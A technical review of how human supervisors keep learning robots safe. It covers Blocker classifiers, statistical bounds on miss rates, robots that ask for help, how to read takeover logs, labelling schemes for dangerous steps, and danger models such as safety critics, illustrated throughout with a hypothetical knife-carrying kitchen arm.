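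Saunders and colleagues suggest ways to reduce each term. A person can't label much faster than one observation every 0.1 seconds, so most of the reduction has to come from the other two. A Blocker might need fewer examples if the person also explained what made an action dangerous, as in the log's "stated reason" field. The program could seek out catastrophes, so that the person sees more of them per hour. Or the person could rest while the program is far from danger and return when it approaches something unfamiliar. They point out that the classifier that decides when to call the person back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

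### What a clean test can prove

If a Blocker catches all of n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is roughly 3/n. This is because a Blocker with miss rate p catches all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 120 cases, the limit is about 2.5%.

Applying the rule to the 120 catastrophes in Pong is generous, because the Blocker was trained on them and a proper test needs new ones. Even so, a 2.5% miss rate is worrying. If the kitchen arm points a knife at somebody ten times a day and the Blocker misses one case in 40, it will fail to stop the arm once every four days on average.

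Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. At the rates in Pong, collecting them would take 111 hours with an untrained program and more than seven years with a careful one. The cases must also be independent, and 3,000 video frames of one knife swing are closer to one case than to 3,000. The rule applies only if future dangers come from the same mix as the test cases. They did not in Road Runner, because training moved the program towards the cases that the Blocker got wrong.

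### Slow worlds and late escapes

The scheme works only if the robot can safely pause while a person decides. Suppose the kitchen arm moves in 5 cm steps that take 0.1 seconds each, and pauses for 0.8 seconds before each step while the supervisor decides. A 4-second trip then takes 36 seconds, which is tedious but possible. A humanoid in the middle of a kick can't pause, because it would fall over. Even when the robot can pause, the scheme relies on a supervisor who stays attentive for hours.

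The danger must also be avoidable at the last moment, as all three catastrophes in the Atari experiments were. In Pong, for example, the paddle can turn back just before it reaches the forbidden zone. But a lost point in the same game may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. Many dangers for robots also have to be prevented in advance, because robots have momentum. At 0.5 m/s, the kitchen arm needs 7.5 cm to brake, like the robot in the separation-distance example. If the supervisor approves a step that leaves the blade 5 cm from a hand at full speed, it is too late to block the next one.

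### Blocking actions several steps ahead

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addressed the problem of momentum. The system learns a model of how the robot moves. Before each action, it uses this model to simulate the next several steps under the current policy, and four Blockers score each simulated state. If the average score for any simulated state exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer action, and the robot executes that instead.

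Xu and colleagues tested their look-ahead system on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. One puck can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. The other can change its speed by only 0.002 per step and needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. They compared the system with a version of the 2017 scheme that had the same Blockers and planner but not the simulated steps. That version prevented catastrophes effectively only with the puck that could stop at once. The look-ahead system reached "almost" zero catastrophes with both pucks and reduced them in the other three tasks, which involved a jointed arm and a four-legged robot.

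The simulation has to cover more time than the robot needs to stop. Simulating further ahead than that used more computing time but prevented few additional catastrophes. The accuracy of the learned model also limits the accuracy of the predictions.

The labelling took about three hours for the pucks and the arm and five for the four-legged robot, at roughly 0.1 seconds per label. Xu and colleagues kept it this short by sometimes starting the robot near the obstacle and by withholding the penalty for collisions, so that it would not learn to stay away too soon. Both methods are harmless in a simulator, but with a real arm they would mean repeatedly sending it towards the obstacle.

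### Robots that ask for help

A person who doesn't have to watch all the time can supervise several robots or do other work. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests a takeover when the state is unfamiliar or risky. To detect unfamiliar states, the method trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measures how much their proposed actions disagree. A state is risky if a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task is low.

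The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of time steps, and the software derives the thresholds from past experience. If the robot has visited 10,000 states, the software sets the risk limit so that only the 100 riskiest exceed it, and sets the unfamiliarity limit the same way. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, a policy trained this way succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. A policy trained with a person watching throughout and deciding when to step in succeeded in 57. With help available, the simulated robot completed all 20 test runs, and a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs completed all 15.

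"Risk" here means the risk of failing at the task, and none of these figures measures harm. The kitchen arm can carry a knife past someone's wrist and still succeed at putting it in the drawer. A budget is also an odd way to set a safety threshold, because it fixes the number of requests in advance, whether the kitchen is empty or full of children.

Later systems have refined when the robot asks for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that uses calibrated uncertainty to choose between acting, asking the user a question and requesting retraining. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to request help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be useful. Twenty people supervised it outdoors while also checking photographs. In ten minutes, it made 10.7 requests on average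 and explored 678 m². Under a fixed rule that triggered a request whenever the robot got stuck or stopped covering new ground, it made 17.0 requests and explored 596 m².

Jiang and colleagues measured exploration and workload. Their reward would be unsuitable for dangerous situations because it penalizes a request for help as unnecessary if nobody responds and the robot makes progress anyway. A robot that asked for help before squeezing past a child, got no answer and happened not to touch the child would learn to ask less often.

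Another way to save labour is to record less. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) kept only the takeovers and the moments just before them, and added these to a small set of full demonstrations. For a rice-scooping task, they recorded 466 seconds instead of 869, and the resulting policy moved more rice. But an operator stood by throughout, and these figures exclude the time spent watching, which is most of the labour in the 2017 formula. They also examined whether a statistical measure of how far the robot's observations are from its training data could help the operator decide when to step in.

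### How much asking is enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) modeled a learner that can ask a mentor what to do and otherwise gets no feedback. They proved that if the share of steps on which the learner asks shrinks to zero over time, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

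The proof represents each possible situation as a point on a line and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next, so the learner can only guess in sections where it has never asked. Suppose the learner takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so about 45% of its steps carry a risk. In the proof, that risk can average 1 in 40,000 per step. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

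Real kitchens are more predictable than this, and Plaut and colleagues show that two assumptions change the result. One is that the mentor's decisions follow a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other is that advice carries over between similar situations, so an action the mentor chose in one is nearly as safe in the other. Their algorithm mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It always asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. Over time, both the fraction of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor shrink to zero.

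The share of steps on which the robot asks a question may shrink extremely slowly. The guaranteed rate depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With one number, halving the share takes about 64 times as many steps. With ten, it takes about four trillion times as many, and describing the joint angles of an arm and the positions of two people takes more than ten. These are worst-case limits, and a real robot might do much better. The assumption about similar situations also needs a suitable measure of similarity. If the measure compares only joint angles and distances, the robot can't tell a knife from a spoon, and applying advice about the spoon to the knife is dangerous.

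In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to learners that must also do their task well, in a world where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the scene. Both papers measure safety relative to the mentor's behavior, so a robot can meet the guarantee and still be as careless as its mentor. Neither paper includes a test on a robot.

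### Replacing the supervisor on real robots

Recent systems automate the takeover itself. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting harm on a real robot. It counts failures that a person had to put right, such as a fragile object hitting a wall. Like the system of Xu and colleagues, it uses a learned model to look a few steps ahead. When the model predicts a failure, a separate recovery policy takes control. On a real arm with three tasks, this cut such failures during training by 73.1% on average. The predictor needs recordings of failures before training starts, so someone has to produce those failures first.

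Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, report much less human involvement, though a person can still override anything the system does. Every so often, their system selects one of three controllers to run the arm. The first is the policy in training. The second steers the arm back towards a recorded successful demonstration. The third is a task program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects and can, for example, reopen the gripper and retry a failed grasp. The system learns which choice works best from the task's reward, minus a penalty for using either of the last two controllers. From time to time, it runs the policy unassisted to measure how much the policy has improved.

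Lin and colleagues trained a real arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. People controlled it for 0.77% of the training steps on average, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL, an established method in which an operator corrects the arm by hand. In the longest run, 131 minutes, people controlled the arm for about 24 seconds. The final success rate averaged 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. Interventions still accounted for 56% of the steps under Lin and colleagues' method, but nearly all were automatic.

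A low rate of human control does not necessarily mean a low rate of danger. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of the system, which triggers a recovery when the arm stops making progress. They argue that most human effort in this kind of training goes into attempts that are "not unsafe yet fail to progress". *Q-OIL* (2026) supports this with a study in which eight people supervised a simulated arm and tended to step in when it stalled. So most of the interventions that UniIntervene++ eliminated probably had little to do with danger. Lin and colleagues say that the remaining takeovers came mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. A safety engineer would want to see those cases, but their paper gives no count of collisions, excessive forces or damaged parts.

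*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that automatically keeps the arm away from obstacles. It steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, which the demonstrator recorded at a safe distance from everything nearby, and sends the arm to a safe recovery point when it detects a risk. This protects against fixed obstacles, but a hand that was not there during the demonstration may be in the path.

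### Whether anyone has reached zero

Of these systems, only the 2017 Blocker was reported to have had zero catastrophes, and only in two games where its designers had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognise. Xu and colleagues came close to zero in their simplest simulation. Li and colleagues counted failures on real robots, and about a quarter of them remained. The other robot experiments measured success, requests for help or time under human control, none of which would reveal a near-miss such as a knife passing close to a wrist.

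Lin and colleagues evaluated their trained policies in 300 attempts, 60 for each task. If they had looked for harmful events and found none, the 3/n rule would still have left an upper limit of 1% per attempt. At that rate, a kitchen arm that makes 100 trips to the drawer each day could make up to one harmful trip a day on average.

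## Working out what an intervention says about danger

Each block used to train the 2017 Blocker labelled a single proposed action. A takeover is harder to interpret. Suppose the person at the counter grabs the kitchen arm while it is carrying a paring knife. The log shows that the person objected to something, but not what it was, when it began, or whether anyone was in danger. The arm may have turned the knife towards the person's wrist two seconds earlier, or it may have been heading for the wrong drawer.

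Periods without a takeover are also ambiguous, because a person who does nothing may approve of what the arm is doing, may be waiting to see what happens, or may not be watching.

### Bad just before a takeover, good enough otherwise

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning, a simple way to read these records. They assume that the person has a range of acceptable behaviour in mind, lets the robot act within it, and takes over as soon as the robot goes outside it. They therefore treat the robot's last few actions before a takeover as bad and its earlier actions as good enough, even if the person would have acted differently. They treat the person's own actions as examples to copy.

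The robot learns a function Q(s, a), which assigns a cost to taking action a in state s, and its policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Training looks for a Q that satisfies three constraints:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for every good-enough action
- Q(s, a) > B for every bad action
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every action a that the person took and every alternative a′

B is a fixed threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. A real log will contain contradictions, so training penalises each violation of the first two constraints by its size. The penalty is 0.4 if Q assigns a cost of 0.4 to an action that nobody interrupted, and 0.3 if Q assigns −0.3 to an action just before a takeover. An action on the correct side of the threshold adds no penalty, however far away it is. The method therefore requires only knowing which side each action belongs on, and a log of emergency stops can supply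 that without any corrections.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to learn to turn right without hitting anything. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car's planner looked 15 steps ahead. They compared the method with HG-DAgger, an established method that copies the person's actions during takeovers and ignores the rest of the record.

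| | Steps under human control | Total steps | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Both methods learned to avoid collisions, and HG-DAgger needed less data. Its car weaved because it had learned mostly from examples of a person swerving out of trouble. The car that also learned from undisturbed driving steered more smoothly but passed slightly closer to obstacles, so the experiment is better evidence that the added data makes driving smoother than that it makes driving safer. The supervisor was told to step in for jerky steering as well as likely collisions, so some of the "bad" labels marked only clumsy turns.

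### Supervisors who wait, trust the robot or react too late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) dropped the assumption that people act at once in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. When people supervised simulated cars in their study, delays arose naturally. Sometimes the supervisor didn't react in time, and sometimes they could see the car drifting and apparently waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to trust a policy more as it improves, which would make them slower to step in.

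Even a short delay in taking over can lead to more collisions. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes an automatic takeover system for simulated driving. Delaying its takeovers by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user that had triggered the takeover from 11.1% to 28.0%.

Delayed interventions also make the labels less accurate. If a person takes over just before a car hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees, but it may not learn to stay on the road. Labeling a longer period before the takeover as dangerous would include the moment when the car left the road, but also many harmless actions.

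Zhu and colleagues' solution starts from a model of the supervisor. They assume that the person has a private sense of how bad each action is, adds this up over the last w steps, and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α:

c(s, a) summed over the last w steps > α

With a tolerance of 2, a slow drift that costs 0.1 per step leads to a takeover after 21 steps, while a swerve that costs 3 leads to one immediately. A distracted supervisor has a higher tolerance. Nobody can measure α directly, but people usually know afterwards roughly how late they were, so the supervisor gives each takeover a grade:

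1. The robot made a minor mistake.
2. The robot would have crashed within ten steps, slowed down substantially, or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. The robot would have crashed without immediate action.
4. The robot had already crashed, or the person could not prevent the crash.

The software then compares pairs of segments, each w steps long. Suppose segment i ended in a takeover and segment j did not, and the supervisor's tolerance during i was at least as high as during j. Segment i must have had the higher total cost, because its total exceeded the tolerance during i, while j's total stayed within a tolerance that was no higher. If the supervisor was barely watching during j, the tolerance may have been higher then than during i, and the software draws no conclusion from that pair. The method therefore gives less weight to the absence of a takeover when the supervisor is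 inattentive.

A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two total costs into a probability:

P(i is worse than j) = e^(cost of i) / (e^(cost of i) + e^(cost of j))

Training adjusts the cost function c until this probability is high for the pairs whose order is known. Another training term adds random noise to the person's actions and requires c to equal the size of the noise, which keeps the costs realistic. The policy then learns to copy the person's corrections and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

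The table shows how often runs ended because the simulated car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

| Environment | Zhu and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

The advantage is large on the highway, where people intervened about 2,200 times, and small at the intersection. Expert Intervention Learning did badly on the highway, probably because the late takeovers led it to label dangerous driving as good enough. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the grades with the tolerance they had asked the supervisor to aim for, the highway figure rose from 34% to 58%.

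Part of the advantage came from extra runs without a supervisor, in which every crash counted as grade 4. Without those runs, the highway figure was 50%. A real robot could not collect such data, because each crash would be an accident.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid. It was too hard for people to control, so a program with a known cost function supervised it. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger's failure rate was about three times as high after long delays as after short ones.

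### Most takeovers are not about danger

*Q-OIL* provides the most detailed evidence on why people step in. Its eight participants tended to take over a simulated robot arm when it stalled. The study covered three tasks, 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used it to estimate, at every step, how close the arm was to success.

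People took over after a period in which the arm had stopped getting closer to success or had moved further away from it. Measured against the best available action, the arm's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, so people did not seem to be reacting to individual bad actions.

People's corrections of the robot arm were often poor. The person's action was better than the arm's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% by chance. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended further from completing the task than when the person took over.

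The study is a limited guide to danger. Participants were supposed to step in when the arm seemed to be failing or making too little progress, and a simulated arm can't hurt anyone, so most takeovers were probably responses to stalls. The researchers also judged corrections only by progress on the task, so pulling a knife away from someone's hand would count as a bad correction. Stalling explains only some of the takeovers. A model that predicted a takeover whenever progress stalled caught 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right.

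People also intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervising a mobile robot said they stepped in when it was stuck, had stopped or was taking an inefficient route. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) concerns software that uses websites, but it adds a reason for intervening that applies to robots too. Some users thought of a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the software choosing something else.

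On real roads, too, most takeovers are routine. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, classified 16,446 takeovers made by 364 drivers of partly automated cars. In 60% of them, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a traffic light or stop sign.

Many takeovers therefore do not indicate danger. If the builder of the kitchen arm trained a danger model on all 900 takeovers in the log, the model might learn mainly to recognise stalls. It could then give a low danger score to a knife moving quickly and smoothly past someone's wrist, because the arm is not stalling. Policies trained to minimise interventions would also fail to distinguish stalls from danger.

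### What silence is worth

People also fail to step in when something is wrong. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026), users could press a button to correct a service robot, and they did so 8 times in 50 tasks. Some users sent no feedback because they hadn't noticed that the robot had failed, even though they were watching it closely.

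The earlier invented example can show how much we learn when the supervisor doesn't intervene. In it, the kitchen arm passed near a person 1,000 times, and 40 of those passes were dangerous. Suppose the supervisor took over in 24 of the dangerous cases and 96 of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 24 | 96 | 20% |
| No takeover | 16 | 864 | 1.8% |

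A takeover is good evidence of danger here, since a pass that led to one is 11 times as likely to have been dangerous as a pass that didn't. Even so, four out of five takeovers happened on harmless passes. The absence of a takeover lowers the probability of danger only from 4% to 1.8%. If the builder labels every pass without a takeover as safe, the danger model will learn that 16 of the 40 dangerous passes were safe. Those 16 probably have something in common, such as happening while the supervisor was looking at the stove. Collecting more data from the same supervisor would then repeat the mistake instead of averaging it out.

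### The seconds after a takeover

Danger can increase after the person takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. A builder who labels everything under human control as safe would therefore often mislabel the most dangerous moment.

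The person's first movements may also be poor examples to copy. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing motion-capture equipment takes over a humanoid. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the robot's hands back, or needed time to get used to its posture. HG-DAgger, which copied this behavior, produced a hesitant policy that did worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE therefore divides each recording into the robot's own actions, the operator's adjustment, and the recovery. It applies a large penalty at the end of the adjustment so that training doesn't treat the operator's fumbling as part of a successful recovery. In a whiteboard-cleaning task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut the success rate from 65% to 50%, but a difference of three successes in 20 trials is weak evidence by itself. With its standard settings, ROVE raised success on this task from 45%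 to 80% over three rounds of training, and from 56.7% to 86.7% on putting bread into a toaster.

The timing of a takeover also affects how much the robot can learn from it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, had a program take over from a simulated arm at six different times during a task with a drawer. They trained a policy for each takeover time, using the same number of expert actions. The policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the program had taken over immediately and in 78% when it had waited until step 80. An early takeover fills much of the recording with things the policy can already do, while one that comes too late misses part of what the policy needs to learn.

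This result concerns skill, and it would be bad advice for someone supervising a robot arm that holds a knife, because waiting for a more instructive recording lets the arm get closer to causing harm. The supervisor can take over early, and the builder can later delete the steps where the policy would have acted as the person did.

Zhao and colleagues also use a cue that can help with labelling. If the expert's first movement reverses the robot's last one, the takeover probably came late. In the kitchen log's example entry, the person pulled the arm the opposite way, so a reviewer should look for the start of the trouble well before that takeover.

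### One takeover, labelled in different ways

Suppose the kitchen arm records its state ten times a second. At 5.5 s it turns a knife so its point faces the person's wrist. The person notices at 7.3 s, needs 0.7 s to react, and grabs the arm at 8.0 s. Of the 80 steps logged before the takeover, the first 55 were safe and the last 25, from 5.5 s to 7.9 s, were dangerous.

A fixed window labels the last second before the takeover as bad. A delay-shifted window allows for reaction time by starting one second before the person noticed the problem. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) used a more cautious version for a sandwich-making robot, labelling the last 1.5 seconds before a takeover as bad and leaving out the 3.5 seconds before that because nobody could be sure whether they were bad.

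| Method | Good | Left out | Bad | Dangerous steps labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed one-second window | 0.0–6.9 s | none | 7.0–7.9 s | 15 of 25 |
| Delay-shifted window | 0.0–6.2 s | none | 6.3–7.9 s | 8 of 25 |
| Sa and colleagues' window | 0.0–2.9 s | 3.0–6.4 s | 6.5–7.9 s | 0 of 25 |

The fixed window labels most of the dangerous steps as good. Shifting it helps, but corrects only for the 0.7 s the person took to react. It can't correct for the 1.8 s before the person noticed the knife, and that delay will differ from one takeover to the next. Sa and colleagues' window mislabels none of the steps it keeps here, but it discards 35 of the 80. It would still fail if the person had taken more than five seconds to respond.

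In Sa and colleagues' own tests, adding labels of this kind to hand-made ones raised the detector's average precision from 0.38 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The correct answers in those tests also came from operators' takeovers, so the score measures how well the detector predicts takeovers, many of which concerned sandwiches rather than danger.

Pairwise comparison compares whole segments instead of labeling single steps. With a window of 30 steps, it requires the segment from 5.0 s to 7.9 s to have a higher total cost than a comparable segment without a takeover. Suppose the cost function initially assigns 0.1 to every step. Both segments then have a total cost of 3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 50% probability that the takeover segment is worse. If training raises the cost of the 25 dangerous steps to 0.2 and lowers all the others to 0, the totals become 5 and 0, and the probability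 rises to 99.3%.

Assigning a cost of 1 to each of the five harmless steps at the start of the segment, and 0 to the rest, would give the same probability. Only other recordings can rule out this assignment. If the arm makes the same harmless movement in many undisturbed segments, assigning a high cost to it would make those segments look bad too. Pairwise comparison can therefore locate an error that nobody marked, but it needs a lot of varied data. If the arm always lifts the knife in the same way just before turning it, the comparisons can't show which of the two movements was the problem.

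### A labelling procedure

A team can review a few hundred takeovers by hand, so it doesn't have to rely on an automatic rule alone. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. The supervisor fills in the log's "stated reason" field, choosing from three reason codes or "don't know". *Danger* means that someone could have been hurt or something damaged, *stall* that the robot had stopped making progress, and *preference* that the person wanted the task done differently. The supervisor can choose more than one, since an arm pushing against a jammed drawer may be both stalled and dangerous.
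2. The supervisor grades how late the takeover was, on a scale like the one Zhu and colleagues used. The scale should leave out slow progress, which the reason code already covers.
3. A reviewer watches the recording from ten seconds before the takeover without seeing the supervisor's answers. The reviewer decides whether there was any danger and, if so, marks when it began and ended. A person may take over because of a misplaced fork without noticing the knife beside their wrist.
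4. A second reviewer does the same independently.
5. If the reviewers disagree about whether there was danger, or can't tell, the event goes into an *unknown* class. If they agree on the danger but put its start at 5.3 s and 6.0 s, the steps before 5.3 s are good, those from 6.0 s until the danger ended are bad, and those in between are unknown.
6. The reviewers apply steps 3 to 5 to the log's random sample of moments without a takeover.

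The second reviewer is worth having because people disagree even about simple categories. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 of their clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels agreed on 79.4%, but much of that agreement would have arisen by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their categories, such as turning and changing lanes, are easier to see on video than danger is.

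The builder should leave the unknown steps out of training but keep the unknown events in the statistics. Suppose the reviewers find that 70 of the kitchen arm's 900 takeovers involved danger and 50 are unknown. If they judged the others correctly, the true share is between 7.8% and 13.3%. Counting the unknown events as safe would hide that uncertainty and teach the danger model that the hardest cases are harmless. If both reviewers spent a minute on each of the 900 recordings, they would need 30 hours in total, a small addition to the 500 hours of supervision that produced the takeovers.

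## Training a model of danger from the labels

Once reviewers have labelled the kitchen arm's takeovers, the builder can use the labels to train a *danger model*, a function that scores how likely a state or action is to lead to a precursor event. The 2017 Blocker was a danger model trained on actions that a person had judged one at a time. The models in this table can also handle danger that develops over several steps.

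| Model | What it needs | What it outputs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention predictor | Recordings with every takeover marked | The chance that a person takes over in the next few steps | There are many hours of supervised running, and most takeovers concern danger |
| Safety critic | Recordings that include some of the events to avoid | The chance of an event at any later time, with distant events counting less | Danger builds up over many steps |
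| Explicit constraint | A few dozen corrections or stops, and a formula with adjustable weights | A limit that an engineer can read and check | Data is scarce, but the builder knows which quantities matter |
| Latent safety filter | Camera recordings with failures labelled | Whether the robot can still avoid a failure | The hazard is visible but hard to measure, such as a spill |

### Predicting the next takeover

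In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements using only a record of when a person had taken over. The person walked nearby with a remote control, steered the robot back onto the pavement after each failure, and handed control back. The method works as follows:

1. Every half metre, the software saves the camera image, the steering command and whether the person is in control.
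2. A network receives one image and a sequence of future steering commands. For each command, it outputs the probability that the person will be in control at that point.
3. Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If the person took over, a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a forecast of 0.1 costs 2.3.
4. Half of the sequences in each training batch end in a takeover. In the raw data there was only about one takeover for every 18 data points, so a network could have done well by never predicting one.
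5. If a takeover cuts a sequence short, the software pads it to full length with random commands and marks all of them as takeovers.
6. To drive, the robot compares thousands of possible command sequences, looks for the lowest total probability of a takeover, executes the first command and plans again.

The padding gives early takeovers more weight. With eight commands per sequence, a takeover with probability 1 adds 6 to the total if it comes at the third command and 1 if it comes at the eighth.

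The data covered 17.4 km of driving over six hours, with 1,926 takeovers, or one every 9 m. On 2.3 km of unfamiliar pavement, the trained robot averaged 87.5 m between takeovers. A robot that copied the recorded driving averaged 13.4 m, and one trained by an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0 m, although Kahn and colleagues could not reproduce either of these two methods exactly. The data used to train the robot that copied driving left out everything within 2 m of a takeover, which may explain part of its poor result.

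The person took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, so the robot learned partly from collisions. A slow robot can bump into a hedge without doing much harm, but the kitchen arm can't collect examples by touching people's wrists with a knife. Its builder would have to rely on takeovers that happened before contact.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot hand with 16 joints. An operator pressed a foot pedal to take over, and a network was trained to predict whether the pedal would be down at the next step. The policy then learned to prefer actions with a low predicted chance of a takeover. At the end of training on a drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps, compared with 11.3% for a similar system without the predictive model.

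Yin and colleagues kept this prediction out of the reward because it describes what an operator does rather than what goes wrong. If it had been part of the reward, one person's habits would have affected the estimated value of every state leading up to a takeover. The operator was also told to press the pedal only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on an object, so the network learned to predict those two problems, not injury.

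### Estimating danger further ahead

A *safety critic* estimates the chance that an event will happen at any later time if the robot carries on with its present policy. It satisfies the equation

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the event is happening in state s and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over what might come next. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes events further in the future count less. Q is 1 at the event itself. If the event is certain and γ is 0.9, Q is 0.9 one step earlier, 0.81 two steps earlier, and 0.73 three steps earlier.

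During training, the software computes the right-hand side for each recorded step with the current network and moves the network's output towards the result. Repeating this spreads the event's score backwards through the recording. The builder has to mark only the event, which avoids the difficulty with fixed windows before a takeover, where the builder had to decide when the danger began.

The choice of γ determines how early the warning comes. In the earlier example, the kitchen arm turned a knife towards a wrist 25 steps before the takeover. If that takeover was certain, a critic with γ = 0.9 would score the turn at 0.07, while one with γ = 0.99 would score it at 0.78. But in *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found that if γ was too high, large scores spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

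Their system has two policies. The task policy pursues the task, and a *recovery policy* takes over whenever the critic's score for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The critic learns from the executed action, because that action produced the outcome. The task policy learns from the action it proposed, so that it can connect its proposals with what follows. Without learning from its proposals, the task policy rarely completed the task, which is another reason to log both the proposed and executed actions.

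A critic can't learn about an event that never appears in its data, so Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately caused constraint violations. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot in various positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. One simulated task had 8,000 recorded steps, 455 of which violated the constraint, and another had 10,000 steps with 1,163 violations. For a task where an arm had to pull a block from among others without toppling them, 1,000 steps were enough. Skipping this preparation made the results much worse.

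Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method's ratio of successes to violations during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and three times as high on a real surgical robot avoiding plastic obstacles. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot had failed to escape it. They suggest using such a critic to call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn.

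The recovery system of Li and colleagues is a direct successor. Its safety critic predicts failures that require a person's help. The builder of the kitchen arm could set c to 1 when the arm exceeds a force limit or when reviewers have labelled a takeover as danger, without staging any collisions.

### Fitting a limit to a few corrections

The kitchen arm's builder may already know that the safe distance for a knife depends on its speed, but not by how much. The constraint could then be

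0.10 m + θ × speed − gap ≤ 0

where θ is an unknown weight. If θ is 0.4 s, a knife moving at 0.5 m/s must stay at least 30 cm from a hand. An engineer can read and test such a limit, which is hard to do with a network's score.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fits constraints of this kind, usually with several weights, from pushes or key presses. The robot repeatedly plans a short distance ahead within the current constraint and executes the first action of the plan. When a person corrects it, the software uses the direction of the correction and ignores its size.

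The method assumes that people correct a robot before it crosses their limit, since a correction after a crash is useless. Each correction therefore rules out constraints so strict that the robot would already have broken them. The method also assumes that people give safety more weight as the limit gets closer. If a person pushes the robot's arm away from its goal, the limit was probably near, which rules out constraints lax enough to put the limit far away.

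With two weights, every candidate constraint is a point in a square, and each correction cuts off part of the square with straight lines. The robot next tries the point at the centre of the largest ellipse that fits into what remains. Any line through that centre removes a good part of the area, whichever way it runs. With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, so the number of corrections is at most

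ln(starting volume / acceptable volume) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

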